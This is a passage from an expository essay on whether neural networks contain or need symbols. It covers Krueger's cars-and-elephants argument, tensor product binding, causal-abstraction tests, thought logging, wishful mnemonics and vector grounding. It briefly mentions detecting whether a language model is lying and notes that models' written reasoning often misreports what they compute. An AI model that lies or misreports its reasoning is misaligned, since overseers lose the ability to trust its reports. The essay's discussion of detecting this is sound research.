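where *c* expresses confidence in the formula. With *c* = 10, a green light and no pedestrian gives an energy of about −5, while every other combination gives almost exactly 0. The network's lowest energy therefore falls where the formula is true, and Tran and colleagues prove that their translation achieves this for any formula in propositional logic, the logic of simple true-or-false statements. They propose placing such a module on top of a larger network as a fairness or safety requirement. The proof covers the module, and the larger network still has to supply the right values for *x*₁ and *x*₂.

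### Cars and elephants

Researchers have to divide their time between these designs and attempts to interpret networks that already exist. In October 2022, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI gave too much weight to mechanistic interpretability and too little to the approach of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He said nearly all of them seemed excited about the first and dismissive of the second. Krueger described Russell's programme as neuro-symbolic, based on modular systems, probabilistic programming (such as ProbLog) and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

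Krueger presents a dilemma. If intelligent behaviour rests on simple principles that people could recognise inside a trained network, then people should be able to build systems from those principles, and symbolic AI has already suggested what some of them might be. It is hard to see why extracting them from a network would be easier than engineering with them from the start. If there are no such principles, interpreting networks will not lead to safe and competitive systems either.

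Krueger illustrated this with someone who wants a safe vehicle and owns a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. The car doesn't run, but its owner can replace the bad parts. The elephant, which represents trained networks, works very well, but making it safe and predictable means tinkering with an animal that nobody designed. A commenter added that software engineers long ago gave up on proving the safety of tangled code that merely passes its tests, and instead write code so that they can prove things about it.

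Krueger called the argument hand-wavy, said it had taken about an hour to write, and did not claim that Russell's approach was clearly better. The elephant-and-car analogy also greatly understates how far ahead trained networks are. The most capable AI systems are trained networks, and no one has built an alternative that matches them.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, broadly agreed with the argument but thought it applied only to a very ambitious kind of interpretability, the complete reverse engineering of a network. He wrote that much less could still be useful. For example, researchers could get some evidence about whether a language model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word. Krueger found this almost trivially true and asked how much evidence such partial methods would give. He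 suspected that detecting lies reliably might require understanding even that choice.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, questioned whether recognising a network's principles would enable engineers to build with them. He would consider interpretability a great success if researchers could divide an advanced network into pieces that match understandable concepts, trace any behaviour to a few of those pieces, and understand how they fit together. He doubted that this was possible, but even if it were, engineers might still be unable to work out which pieces to make and how to connect them, and training might remain the easier way to get them. This seems to be the stronger reply, because it refutes the first half of the dilemma. Someone could find the pattern for a red light in a trained network without knowing how to write a program that recognises red lights. John Wentworth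 objected that symbols engineered into a system need grounding too.

Krueger soon restated the argument more mildly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)* (2022). Deep learning produces advanced systems that people understand poorly, while what Russell calls "well-founded AI" produces systems that people understand well but can do less. Researchers can reverse-engineer the advanced systems to understand them better, or engineer the well-understood ones to make them more advanced. Krueger thought that competitive pressure favoured reverse engineering and safety favoured engineering, and that researchers could do both.

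A reader of the follow-up pointed out that a large program can have a comment on every line and still contain bugs that its programmers never foresaw, so well-founded systems would need interpreting too. Krueger agreed that they would need testing, and said that both approaches face the same main obstacle, which is that people may not be able to understand a complete explanation of a very complex system, whether they designed the system or analyzed it.

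## The view that trained networks already contain symbols that can be read out

Some researchers think training already produces symbols inside a network, so nobody has to build them in. A network that drives a car might compute with something close to `red_light` and `pedestrian_in_path`, even though its activations look like meaningless numbers. If so, researchers can keep the most capable systems and look for the symbols inside them. Smolensky (1988) argued for an early version of this view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. At the time it was mostly theory, and he thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

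### The binding problem

Many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). The assumption has worked well for finding single concepts with probes and sparse autoencoders, but it fails when order affects meaning. A sum is the same in any order, so a network that stored its inputs this way would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically, and would do the same with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

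Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the problem of how a network ties each item, called a filler, to the position it occupies, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" occupies the role of subject.

One solution is to give every pair of word and role its own vector, so that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" are two separate concepts. This is the network of atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. It would also need 500,000 vectors to cover 50,000 words and ten roles, and learning one vector would not help with learning another.

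Another solution is to reserve a group of units for each role. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. It took in seven letters at a time, each in its own pool of units, much as an ordinary computer keeps values in separate registers. Smolensky thought registers were unnatural in a network. Networks get much of their power from spreading each item over many units, and he wanted to spread the roles the same way.

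### Tensor product representations

His method gives each filler and each role a vector. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which produces a table of numbers called the tensor product, written *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole sentence.

Take cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Each row of a table belongs to an entry of the filler and each column to an entry of the role:

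```
                  cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object      sum

cats chase dogs        1 0                0 0            1 0
                       0 0        +       0 1      =     0 1

                  dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object      sum

dogs chase cats        0 0                0 1            0 1
                       1 0        +       0 0      =     1 0
```

The two sentences now have different representations. The verb would need its own role and would add the same table to both. An operation called unbinding recovers the subject by multiplying each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is "cats". The same steps on the other table give (0, 1), which is "dogs".

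With these simple vectors, the first column holds the subject and the second holds the object, so the columns are still registers. The method also works when the roles overlap. Let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Then "cats chase dogs" becomes

```
1  1
1 −1
```

and each column mixes the subject with the object. Multiplying the rows by (½, ½) still gives (1, 0), or "cats", because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied by the subject vector and 0 when multiplied by the object vector. Such an unbinding vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If subject and object had the same vector, the two sentences would become identical again.

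McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general form:

*W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

The sum runs over all pairs of fillers and roles. The matrix *W* stretches, rotates and reshapes the result into a vector, and *b* shifts it. These steps can hide a simple structure from people. Suppose A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so that the letter pair CA is (3, 1). Let *W* replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference, and let *b* add 5 to the second. CA is now (4, 7) and AC is (4, 3). A person would struggle to guess the letters from these numbers, but a network can easily undo the change, because undoing it takes only additions and multiplications by fixed weights.

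Smolensky began this work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that representations in networks have no parts. In a tensor product representation, anyone who knows the role vectors can recover the parts. "Cats" also contributes the same vector whether it is the subject or the object, so a system with the vectors for one sentence can also represent the sentence with its subject and object swapped. This shows that networks can be systematic. It doesn't answer the further complaint that nothing about networks guarantees it, since a designer chose these vectors and a network that learns its own might represent sentences differently.

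Some connectionists thought such designs were unnecessary, because a network with the right learning rule would find its own representations of sentences, as a child does. Smolensky replied that the learning rules of the time weren't powerful enough, and that even if they were, "we will still need to explain how the representation is done". Observation alone had failed to explain even networks that did much simpler things. Large language models have since learned to represent sentences without anyone designing how. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, argue that such models develop tensor product structure by themselves, and report that vectors computed from an equation of the form above can replace those of several networks with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

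### Three positions on networks and symbols

McCoy and colleagues compare their view with two older ones. One is eliminativism, which they attribute to Rumelhart, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows scientists to drop symbols from theories of thought. They accept that a rule can roughly summarise what a mind or a network does, but deny that it describes the actual process.

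Implementationalism holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Its best-known defenders are Fodor, Pylyshyn, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Smolensky's position, limitivism, is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. In 1988 he proposed that the activity of a single unit usually stands for something finer than a concept people have a word for. A network's output results from many soft constraints, which are numerical preferences that can outweigh one another. At a higher level, the network can appear to follow hard rules, such as those of grammar, but its behaviour will sometimes depart from them. Smolensky later compared this to particle physics, where discrete kinds of particles with exact symmetries exist within continuous vector spaces.

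The three positions predict different results when a researcher unbinds the subject of "cats chase dogs" in a trained network. An implementationalist expects (1, 0), or at least a vector that the rest of the network always treats as exactly "cats". A limitivist expects something like (0.96, 0.07), which the rest of the network usually treats as "cats". An eliminativist would be surprised if one unbinding step worked for many different sentences.

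Smolensky did not want networks to implement symbol systems exactly. He thought this might produce programs that ran faster and coped better with hardware faults, but that they would be as brittle as other symbolic AI. McCoy and colleagues add evidence that trained networks do not implement symbol systems exactly. When they edited the supposed symbols inside one language model, its output changed as predicted about 90 per cent of the time. That is too often for the symbols to be irrelevant, but less often than an exact symbol system would produce. The other 10 per cent could be noise, or it could come from whatever allows networks to combine rules with the fuzzier statistical patterns of language.

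Limitivism fits these results, but it would also fit many others. McCoy and colleagues do not commit to a particular limit, which could be endless training, unlimited size or perfect numerical precision. The position would be easier to test if it predicted, for example, that larger networks come closer to exact symbols.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks combine familiar parts in new ways well enough to undermine the classic argument that human minds must be symbolic. For instance, about 67 per cent of the sentences the language model GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. In their account, symbols describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, and the network's internal process approximates the solution. They suspect this process lies somewhere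 between implementing symbols and doing without them.

Griffiths and colleagues also point out that these networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as sentences and computer code. Symbolic structure in a language model may therefore depend on structure in its training text. A network that learns to drive from camera images might have less symbolic structure.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

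A symbolic description can fit a network's vectors even if the network doesn't use the structure it describes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to test whether the network uses it. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, guess which activations correspond to each step, and check the guess with causal interventions.

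An interchange intervention tests whether a network stores a particular intermediate value at a particular location. For example, researchers might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers first adds two of them, stores that sum at some location, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on (4, 5, 6). The researchers run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at the supposed location of the first sum with those from the run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9 and the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, which is the wrong answer for both inputs.

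A single success proves little. If the location held the sum of the *last* two numbers, the network would add 1 to 5 + 6 and also output 12. Copying from a different run, such as one on (4, 5, 9), can tell the two hypotheses apart:

| What the location holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
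| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |

The prediction therefore has to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the prediction for the first sum holds for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for the third number at its own location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that each change to a variable in the algorithm has a matching change in the network with the same effect on the output.

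Passing this test shows both what information a location carries and how the network uses it, while a probe cannot show how the information is used. Geiger and colleagues demonstrated this by building a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. They also applied their method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network that scored 88 per cent on a hard benchmark partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, and one that scored 46 per cent showed no such match.

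In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this relation as a general definition of when a readable algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. They warn that without such a definition, interpretability researchers risk telling "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside the network. They are optimistic about testing explanations of networks because researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, the weather or an economy.

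Passing the test doesn't establish what a symbol stands for outside the network. Suppose researchers copy the supposed `red_light` pattern from a run on a red light into a run on an open road, and the car stops. If another car was braking in the first run, a pattern for brake lights would pass the same test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern inside the system, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. The swap is much better evidence about the vehicle than about the content. Passing also doesn't rule out other algorithms that would pass the same test.

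In practice, networks often pass only some of the tests. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a small version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They looked for the first sum in each of its 12 layers. A network may spread a quantity over many units, so their method searches for directions in the activations and swaps only the part of the activation vector along them.

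Through layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the sum of the first two numbers passed more of the tests than the other two partial sums. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the second number it has access to the first but not the third. Even so, the hypothesis that the network computes this partial sum was only partly accurate. Only the hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers in a single step passed perfectly in every layer, and it doesn't explain how the network adds them.

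Pîslar and colleagues note that a hypothesised algorithm that passes 70 per cent of its tests might be mostly right about the network or completely misleading. They suggest using different algorithms for different inputs, and reporting both how often the swaps succeed and what share of the inputs has an informative algorithm. On a logic task with 64 inputs, no single algorithm covered much more than half of the inputs without a failed swap, but one combination covered 88 per cent. Part of this gain arises because the procedure assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded. To predict the network's behaviour, one would also need to know which algorithm applies to each input.

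### From concepts to beliefs and goals

A complete list of the concepts active in a network would still leave out much of what people want to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system with two active concepts, *humans* and *kill*. The system might represent an order to kill people or an order not to. How it relates to a proposition also matters, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start one. Philosophers call states such as believing and wanting propositional attitudes, and Chalmers argues that interpretability research should aim to find these as well as concepts.

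David Chalmers proposes a long-term challenge called thought logging, which means building a system that records another AI system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, as they change. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A full log may be impossible, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the log would have to include only attitudes that are active or important.

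The philosopher David Lewis described a similar project in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a person named Karl, and asked how one could work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows all this about a human being, but Chalmers notes that researchers can know nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system.

Getting from those facts to attitudes requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent something. Chalmers takes two principles from the philosophy of mind. On the first, a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, for instance by becoming active when cats are present. On the second, it represents cats if the system uses it in behaviour directed at cats. Probes test whether a state carries information and causal interventions test whether the system uses it, so the two together make a stronger case than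 either alone. In one study, researchers trained a probe on the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello, to detect whether a black piece was on the square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece on that square.

Chalmers found that no existing method came close to thought logging. Sparse autoencoders can produce an open-ended list of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they do not show how *Australia* and *hot* combine into *Australia is hot*, which is the binding problem again. Propositional probes, which can read out simple facts such as where a person in a story lives, were a first step. Probes did not obviously extend to goals, because training one requires examples whose right answers are already known. Many language models write out their reasoning in sentences that can mention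 goals, but these are often inaccurate or incomplete accounts of what the model computes.

Chalmers's project requires less of a network than Smolensky's theory does. Chalmers says it does not require a language of thought, and he uses "attitude" in a broad sense that does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. This is compatible with Harnad's denial that a thermostat is symbolic, because a proposition can describe what a whole system does without matching any symbol inside it. People could therefore learn a great deal about an AI system from a successful thought log, but the log would not prove that the system computes with symbols.

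### Reading symbols out and designing them in

If training produces symbols anyway, researchers could read them out instead of building them in. Nobody would have to label bone spurs or write rules before training, and researchers could study the most capable networks as they are. But they would still have to supply some symbols themselves. McCoy and colleagues have to propose the fillers and roles before they can look for them, and an interchange test requires an algorithm to check, so researchers would miss any symbol that nobody had thought of.

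The two approaches can also support each other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that knowing which structures emerge in training could help people design better networks. If the structures were flawed, designers could encourage better ones, and if they were robust, designers could help networks learn them with less training.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) combines the approaches more directly by making the interchange test part of training. In the adding example, the procedure would swap the activations at the location chosen for the first sum and adjust the weights if the output is not 12. The designer chooses the algorithm in advance, as with KBANN, but the network does not need a separate labelled unit for each concept. Researchers can later use the same kind of swap to check whether the network has the intended structure.

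If McCoy and colleagues are right that trained networks contain principles people can recognise, Krueger would ask why people shouldn't build systems from those principles directly. People could do that for the tasks in this research. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all of the tasks they analysed were fully systematic, meaning that a simple symbolic program could do each one perfectly. Reading symbols out would be more valuable for tasks such as understanding everyday language, where networks outperform every known symbolic algorithm, but McCoy and colleagues leave those tasks to future work.

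## The view that a name does not give a symbol its meaning

People who build symbols into networks and people who read symbols out of them both attach words to parts of a system. Other researchers distrust these words because a label such as `red_light` records what the engineer intends or believes a number to represent, and the number may correspond to something else. Programmers made this complaint about symbolic AI well before Harnad wrote about grounding.

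### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his field's habit of naming part of a program after the ability its programmer hopes it has, which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "understand" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott thought such a programmer would mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself".

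His test was to replace the important names with meaningless ones, such as G0034, and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Semantic networks, in which labelled nodes stand for concepts and links stand for relations between them, did badly on this test. A program could store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program has stored only that happiness is a G1073, and the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it either.

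McDermott also suggested that researchers name code more honestly, by describing what it does. If a researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, the loop can be called NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Readers can check that name against the code and see that the theory still needs defending. A name like `red_light` is harder to check because the code does not show what is happening on the road.

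AI safety researchers still repeat this warning. Both *danger of suggestive terminology* and *Truly Part Of You*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quote McDermott at length. Yudkowsky's essay extends the test by replacing every name at once, which leaves expressions like G1071(G1072, G1073) that nobody could interpret.

### Wentworth's argument from renaming

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same test to interpretability in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He disagrees with the common view that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are easy to interpret and that neural networks are not.

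He starts with a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram can be used to calculate probabilities. If the chance of rain in spring is 0.5, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 0.2, and either one always wets the pavement, then the chance of a wet pavement is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

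Next, Wentworth replaces the names with random strings. The calculation still gives 0.6, but a reader no longer knows what has a 0.6 chance of happening. The same diagram could equally describe something unrelated, such as how well Wentworth sleeps:

| Random string | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| `k7f` | Season | Season |
| `q2m` | Rain | Room temperature |
| `z9d` | Sprinkler | Exercise |
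| `b4x` | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep |
| `t1r` | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

Wentworth accepts the objection that a causal diagram was never supposed to connect its variables to the world, but he thinks that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". When researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they count it as a success because they have learned what the neuron corresponds to. The equivalent task for a causal diagram is to cover up the label "tree" and find out what the node tracks. Wentworth argues that people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He adds that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, since people aren't misled into thinking they know what an unlabelled unit means.

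Marra and colleagues described neuro-symbolic systems as interpretable by design if the symbols keep their meaning in the neural part. If Wentworth is right, meeting that condition is most of the work of making such a system interpretable.

### How far the argument goes

A reviewer who liked Wentworth's argument pointed out that the post's title is too strong. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the program is easier to interpret.

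The pavement diagram shows why. Someone who has lost the labels but still has a list of the five names can match names to nodes in 120 ways. The arrows rule out all but two. Season must be the node that no arrow points to, slippery pavement must be the node with no arrow leaving it, and wet pavement must be the node with two arrows coming in. Some weather records would then distinguish rain from the sprinkler. But without the list, the sleep reading fits the arrows just as well, and to choose between the readings one has to find out where the numbers come from.

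The reviewer's point about size also has a limit, because people can interpret neither system if the probabilistic program needs a trillion parameters and the neural network a quadrillion. The reviewer suggested that a better title would say that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

Another commenter thought deep networks are hard to read because they are learned. A neural network is readable if a person chooses what each unit stands for and sets the weights to match, which is how KBANN begins. Causal diagrams look readable because people usually write them by hand, but the nodes in a learned diagram with a billion nodes would have no names. This explains the belief that Wentworth attacks, but it does not undermine his conclusion about systems that learn their own variables.

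A commenter who works on probabilistic programming pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator as large symbolic models that people had written by hand. The commenter said these were far easier to interpret than learned networks, even if no one person could understand the whole of one. A sceptic replied that a model of the entire world would be perhaps a billion times more complicated than the small examples in research papers. It would have to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to the dress rules people follow after Labor Day, and nobody knew how to attach reliable English labels to all that automatically.

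Wentworth also overstates his case when he says that a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than an unlabelled neuron. A label is a definite claim that someone can test. A programmer can compare `rain` with a rain gauge for a month, whereas a researcher with an unlabelled neuron first has to guess what it might track. If the programmer connected the gauge to the variable, little is left to discover. The label's advantage shrinks when the value comes from a trained network, because nobody chose which pixels matter.

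### Wentworth and Krueger on grounding

Wentworth raised the argument again in October 2022 in reply to David Krueger, who had compared trained networks to an elephant and engineered systems to a broken-down car. Wentworth said that nobody had a car, broken or otherwise, and that symbolic AI was more like the car in *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car only if one can't see the legs of the people running underneath. The runners represent the people who supply the symbols' meanings.

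One of Krueger's two answers was that much of interpretability is about how a network uses its concepts in a larger algorithm, where the argument from renaming doesn't apply. This seems right. If researchers found that a network was carrying out a known method of inference on an enormous diagram, they would have learned a great deal even if every node were unnamed. Someone who builds a system with such diagrams knows the method from the start. Wentworth partly accepted Krueger's point.

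Krueger's other answer was that engineers use symbolic methods partly to make systems modular, with separate parts that pass information to one another. Wentworth replied that modularity is of limited use if nobody robustly knows what the symbols passed between the modules mean. Suppose a perception module sends `red_light` to a planning module. An engineer can prove that the planner stops the car whenever it receives `red_light`, but the car will still drive through a red light if the perception module has learned to send `red_light` for brake lights instead of traffic lights. Training a network to output the right symbols on the training images does not rule this out, and experiments on reasoning shortcuts have produced such errors. Wentworth favoured using networks to ground symbols and building readable logic on top of them, but he thought interpretability had to come first.

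Krueger questioned what "interpretability" meant in that claim. If the word meant mechanistic interpretability as researchers currently practise it, he thought the claim was false. He thought it was also false if the word meant understanding the grounding well enough to be justifiably confident in it, because a system's symbols could be well grounded without anyone having good reason to believe so. If the word meant only having well-grounded symbols, he considered the claim a tautology. Krueger agreed that justified confidence was much better than luck, but thought it might come from a theory of how to train systems to ground symbols as intended, from empirical work, or from either combined with mechanistic interpretability.

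Testing can give real evidence about a symbol such as `red_light` without any knowledge of the network's internals. If a perception module labels 1,000 randomly chosen road images without a mistake, its error rate on images of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a module with a higher rate would label all 1,000 correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. The test provides little evidence about roads that differ from those in the sample, and Krueger doubted that any of his alternatives would give as much confidence as people would like. He seems right on the narrow point that looking inside the network is not the only way to check a symbol. But his alternatives all start from Wentworth's premise that the name is no evidence, and an engineer who wants a modular system still has to check what the symbols mean.

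### The vector grounding problem

Wentworth and Krueger assumed that a network's internal states can correspond to things in the world. Some philosophers doubt that this is true of language models, which learn mostly from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply Harnad's question about symbols to vectors, asking how vectors that a network handles purely as numbers could refer to anything without a person to interpret them.

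Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the doubt with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Even if its replies about coconuts always make sense, it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, and only the castaways seem to give the messages any meaning.

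People who argue about this often use the word "grounding" for different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | What dogs look, sound and feel like to the system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
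| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. An image of a dog inside a computer raises the same question as the word "dog". The same objection applies to Harnad's sensorimotor solution, and it means that adding a camera to a language model is not enough.

For referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that philosophers developed for brains. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution or learning kept the state because carrying this information was useful. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so when an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

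Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no problem in that, since most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still talk about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about words. They argue that models can meet it mainly because developers train them further on human preferences. When people prefer the more truthful of two answers, training makes such answers more likely and strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right, which depends on the world. They argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself, as in the network that learned to track an Othello board because this helped it predict legal moves.

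The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that such a marginal stage of training could determine whether a model has meaning, when models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since many simple organisms have meaningful internal states.

Their theory also implies that if a network received exactly the same weights as a trained one by pure chance, its internal states would represent nothing, because no learning process selected them. The network would still give the same answers. So nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a state is grounded in this sense. Grounding also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a state can have the function of tracking red lights and do it badly. A solution to the vector grounding problem would therefore not establish whether `red_light` is reliable, which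 a passenger needs to know.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. *Language writ large* (2025) keeps to the sensorimotor standard, which text-only models fail completely. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, allows these models a limited kind of reference that derives from human language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of showing that a model is grounded if grounding is not evidence that it understands anything.

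Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, considers the dispute open and describes conceptual role semantics, a theory in which reference matters much less. It holds that a symbol gets its meaning mostly from its part in thought and inference. For example, people understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" without being connected to any baby. If words get their meaning this way, whether a language model's words have meaning depends mainly on whether its concepts stand in the right relations to one another.

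Researchers can test this. Suppose a model has learned from text that north is opposite south and east is opposite west. There are eight ways to match those four words to the real directions that keep the opposites opposite. Showing the model which way is north leaves two, and also showing it east leaves one. Pavlick reports that her group ran tests like this with directions and colours, giving models a few examples that paired words with positions or colour values. The largest models did significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly. After seeing the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, they could infer the word for a distant colour such as navy.

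This qualifies the argument from renaming. A rich enough pattern of relations can rule out nearly every wrong reading, as the arrows did in the pavement diagram, and a few examples from the world can rule out the others. But the experiment began with colours that people had already named. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's internal states represent features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept, even though people wrote the training text.

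## The view that human symbols are the wrong vocabulary for networks

Some researchers think human symbols such as `red_light` are the wrong vocabulary for a network, even when the labels are accurate. A network may drive well because it doesn't divide the road into the categories people use. If so, building human symbols into it would limit its performance, and describing it in terms of red lights and pedestrians would leave out much of what it computes. Eliminativists, who want to drop symbols from theories of thought, hold the most radical version of this view. A milder version is that networks represent some concepts that people don't have words for yet.

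### Rules as summaries of graded computation

The connectionists of the 1980s used English verbs to argue their case. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". They seem to discover a rule, "add -ed", apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that went through similar stages without containing any rule. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. The network began putting regular endings on irregular verbs it had got right, and recovered with more training.

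A simplified example shows how one set of weights can produce both regular and irregular past tenses. Suppose a network gives each possible past tense a score and picks the highest. Every verb adds 2 to the score for "-ed". A verb that ends in "-ing" adds 1.5 to the score for changing "i" to "u", and if it also starts with "s" followed by another consonant, it adds 1 more.

| Verb | Score for "-ed" | Score for "i" to "u" | Past tense |
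|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 2 | 0 | walked |
| ping | 2 | 1.5 | pinged |
| sting | 2 | 2.5 | stung |
| spling (made up) | 2 | 2.5 | splung |

A linguist could summarise the three real verbs with the rule "add '-ed'" and a list of exceptions containing only "sting". The summary gets all three right, but the network contains neither the rule nor the list. For the made-up verb, the summary predicts "splinged", but the network produces "splung", and English speakers often give answers like "splung" too. If training on many regular verbs raised the weight for "-ed" from 2 to 3, the network would produce "stinged" until further training raised the other weights.

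Rumelhart and McClelland regarded the rules of symbolic psychology as approximate descriptions of what emerges from many small interactions. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that Rumelhart and McClelland's network relapsed because its training verbs changed abruptly, which doesn't happen to children. This is a serious objection to the network as a model of how children learn. It matters less for AI, because the network still shows that a system without rules can produce behaviour people would describe with a rule.

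Some newer evidence also fits the graded account. Griffiths and colleagues report that people often depart from strict rules when they combine familiar parts in new ways, and that networks trained on many related tasks match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Knowledge of the world also interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid, which wouldn't happen in a system that only applied the rules of logic.

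### Hinton's comparison with the aether

Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Rumelhart and McClelland and later shared a Turing Award for deep learning, has gone further than either of them. In March 2015 he gave a talk called "Aetherial Symbols" at a Stanford symposium. Gary Marcus, who also spoke there, recalls in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, 2022) that Hinton compared symbols to the aether, one of the greatest mistakes in science. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves needed the aether to travel through, but dropped the idea when experiments failed to detect it and relativity made it unnecessary.

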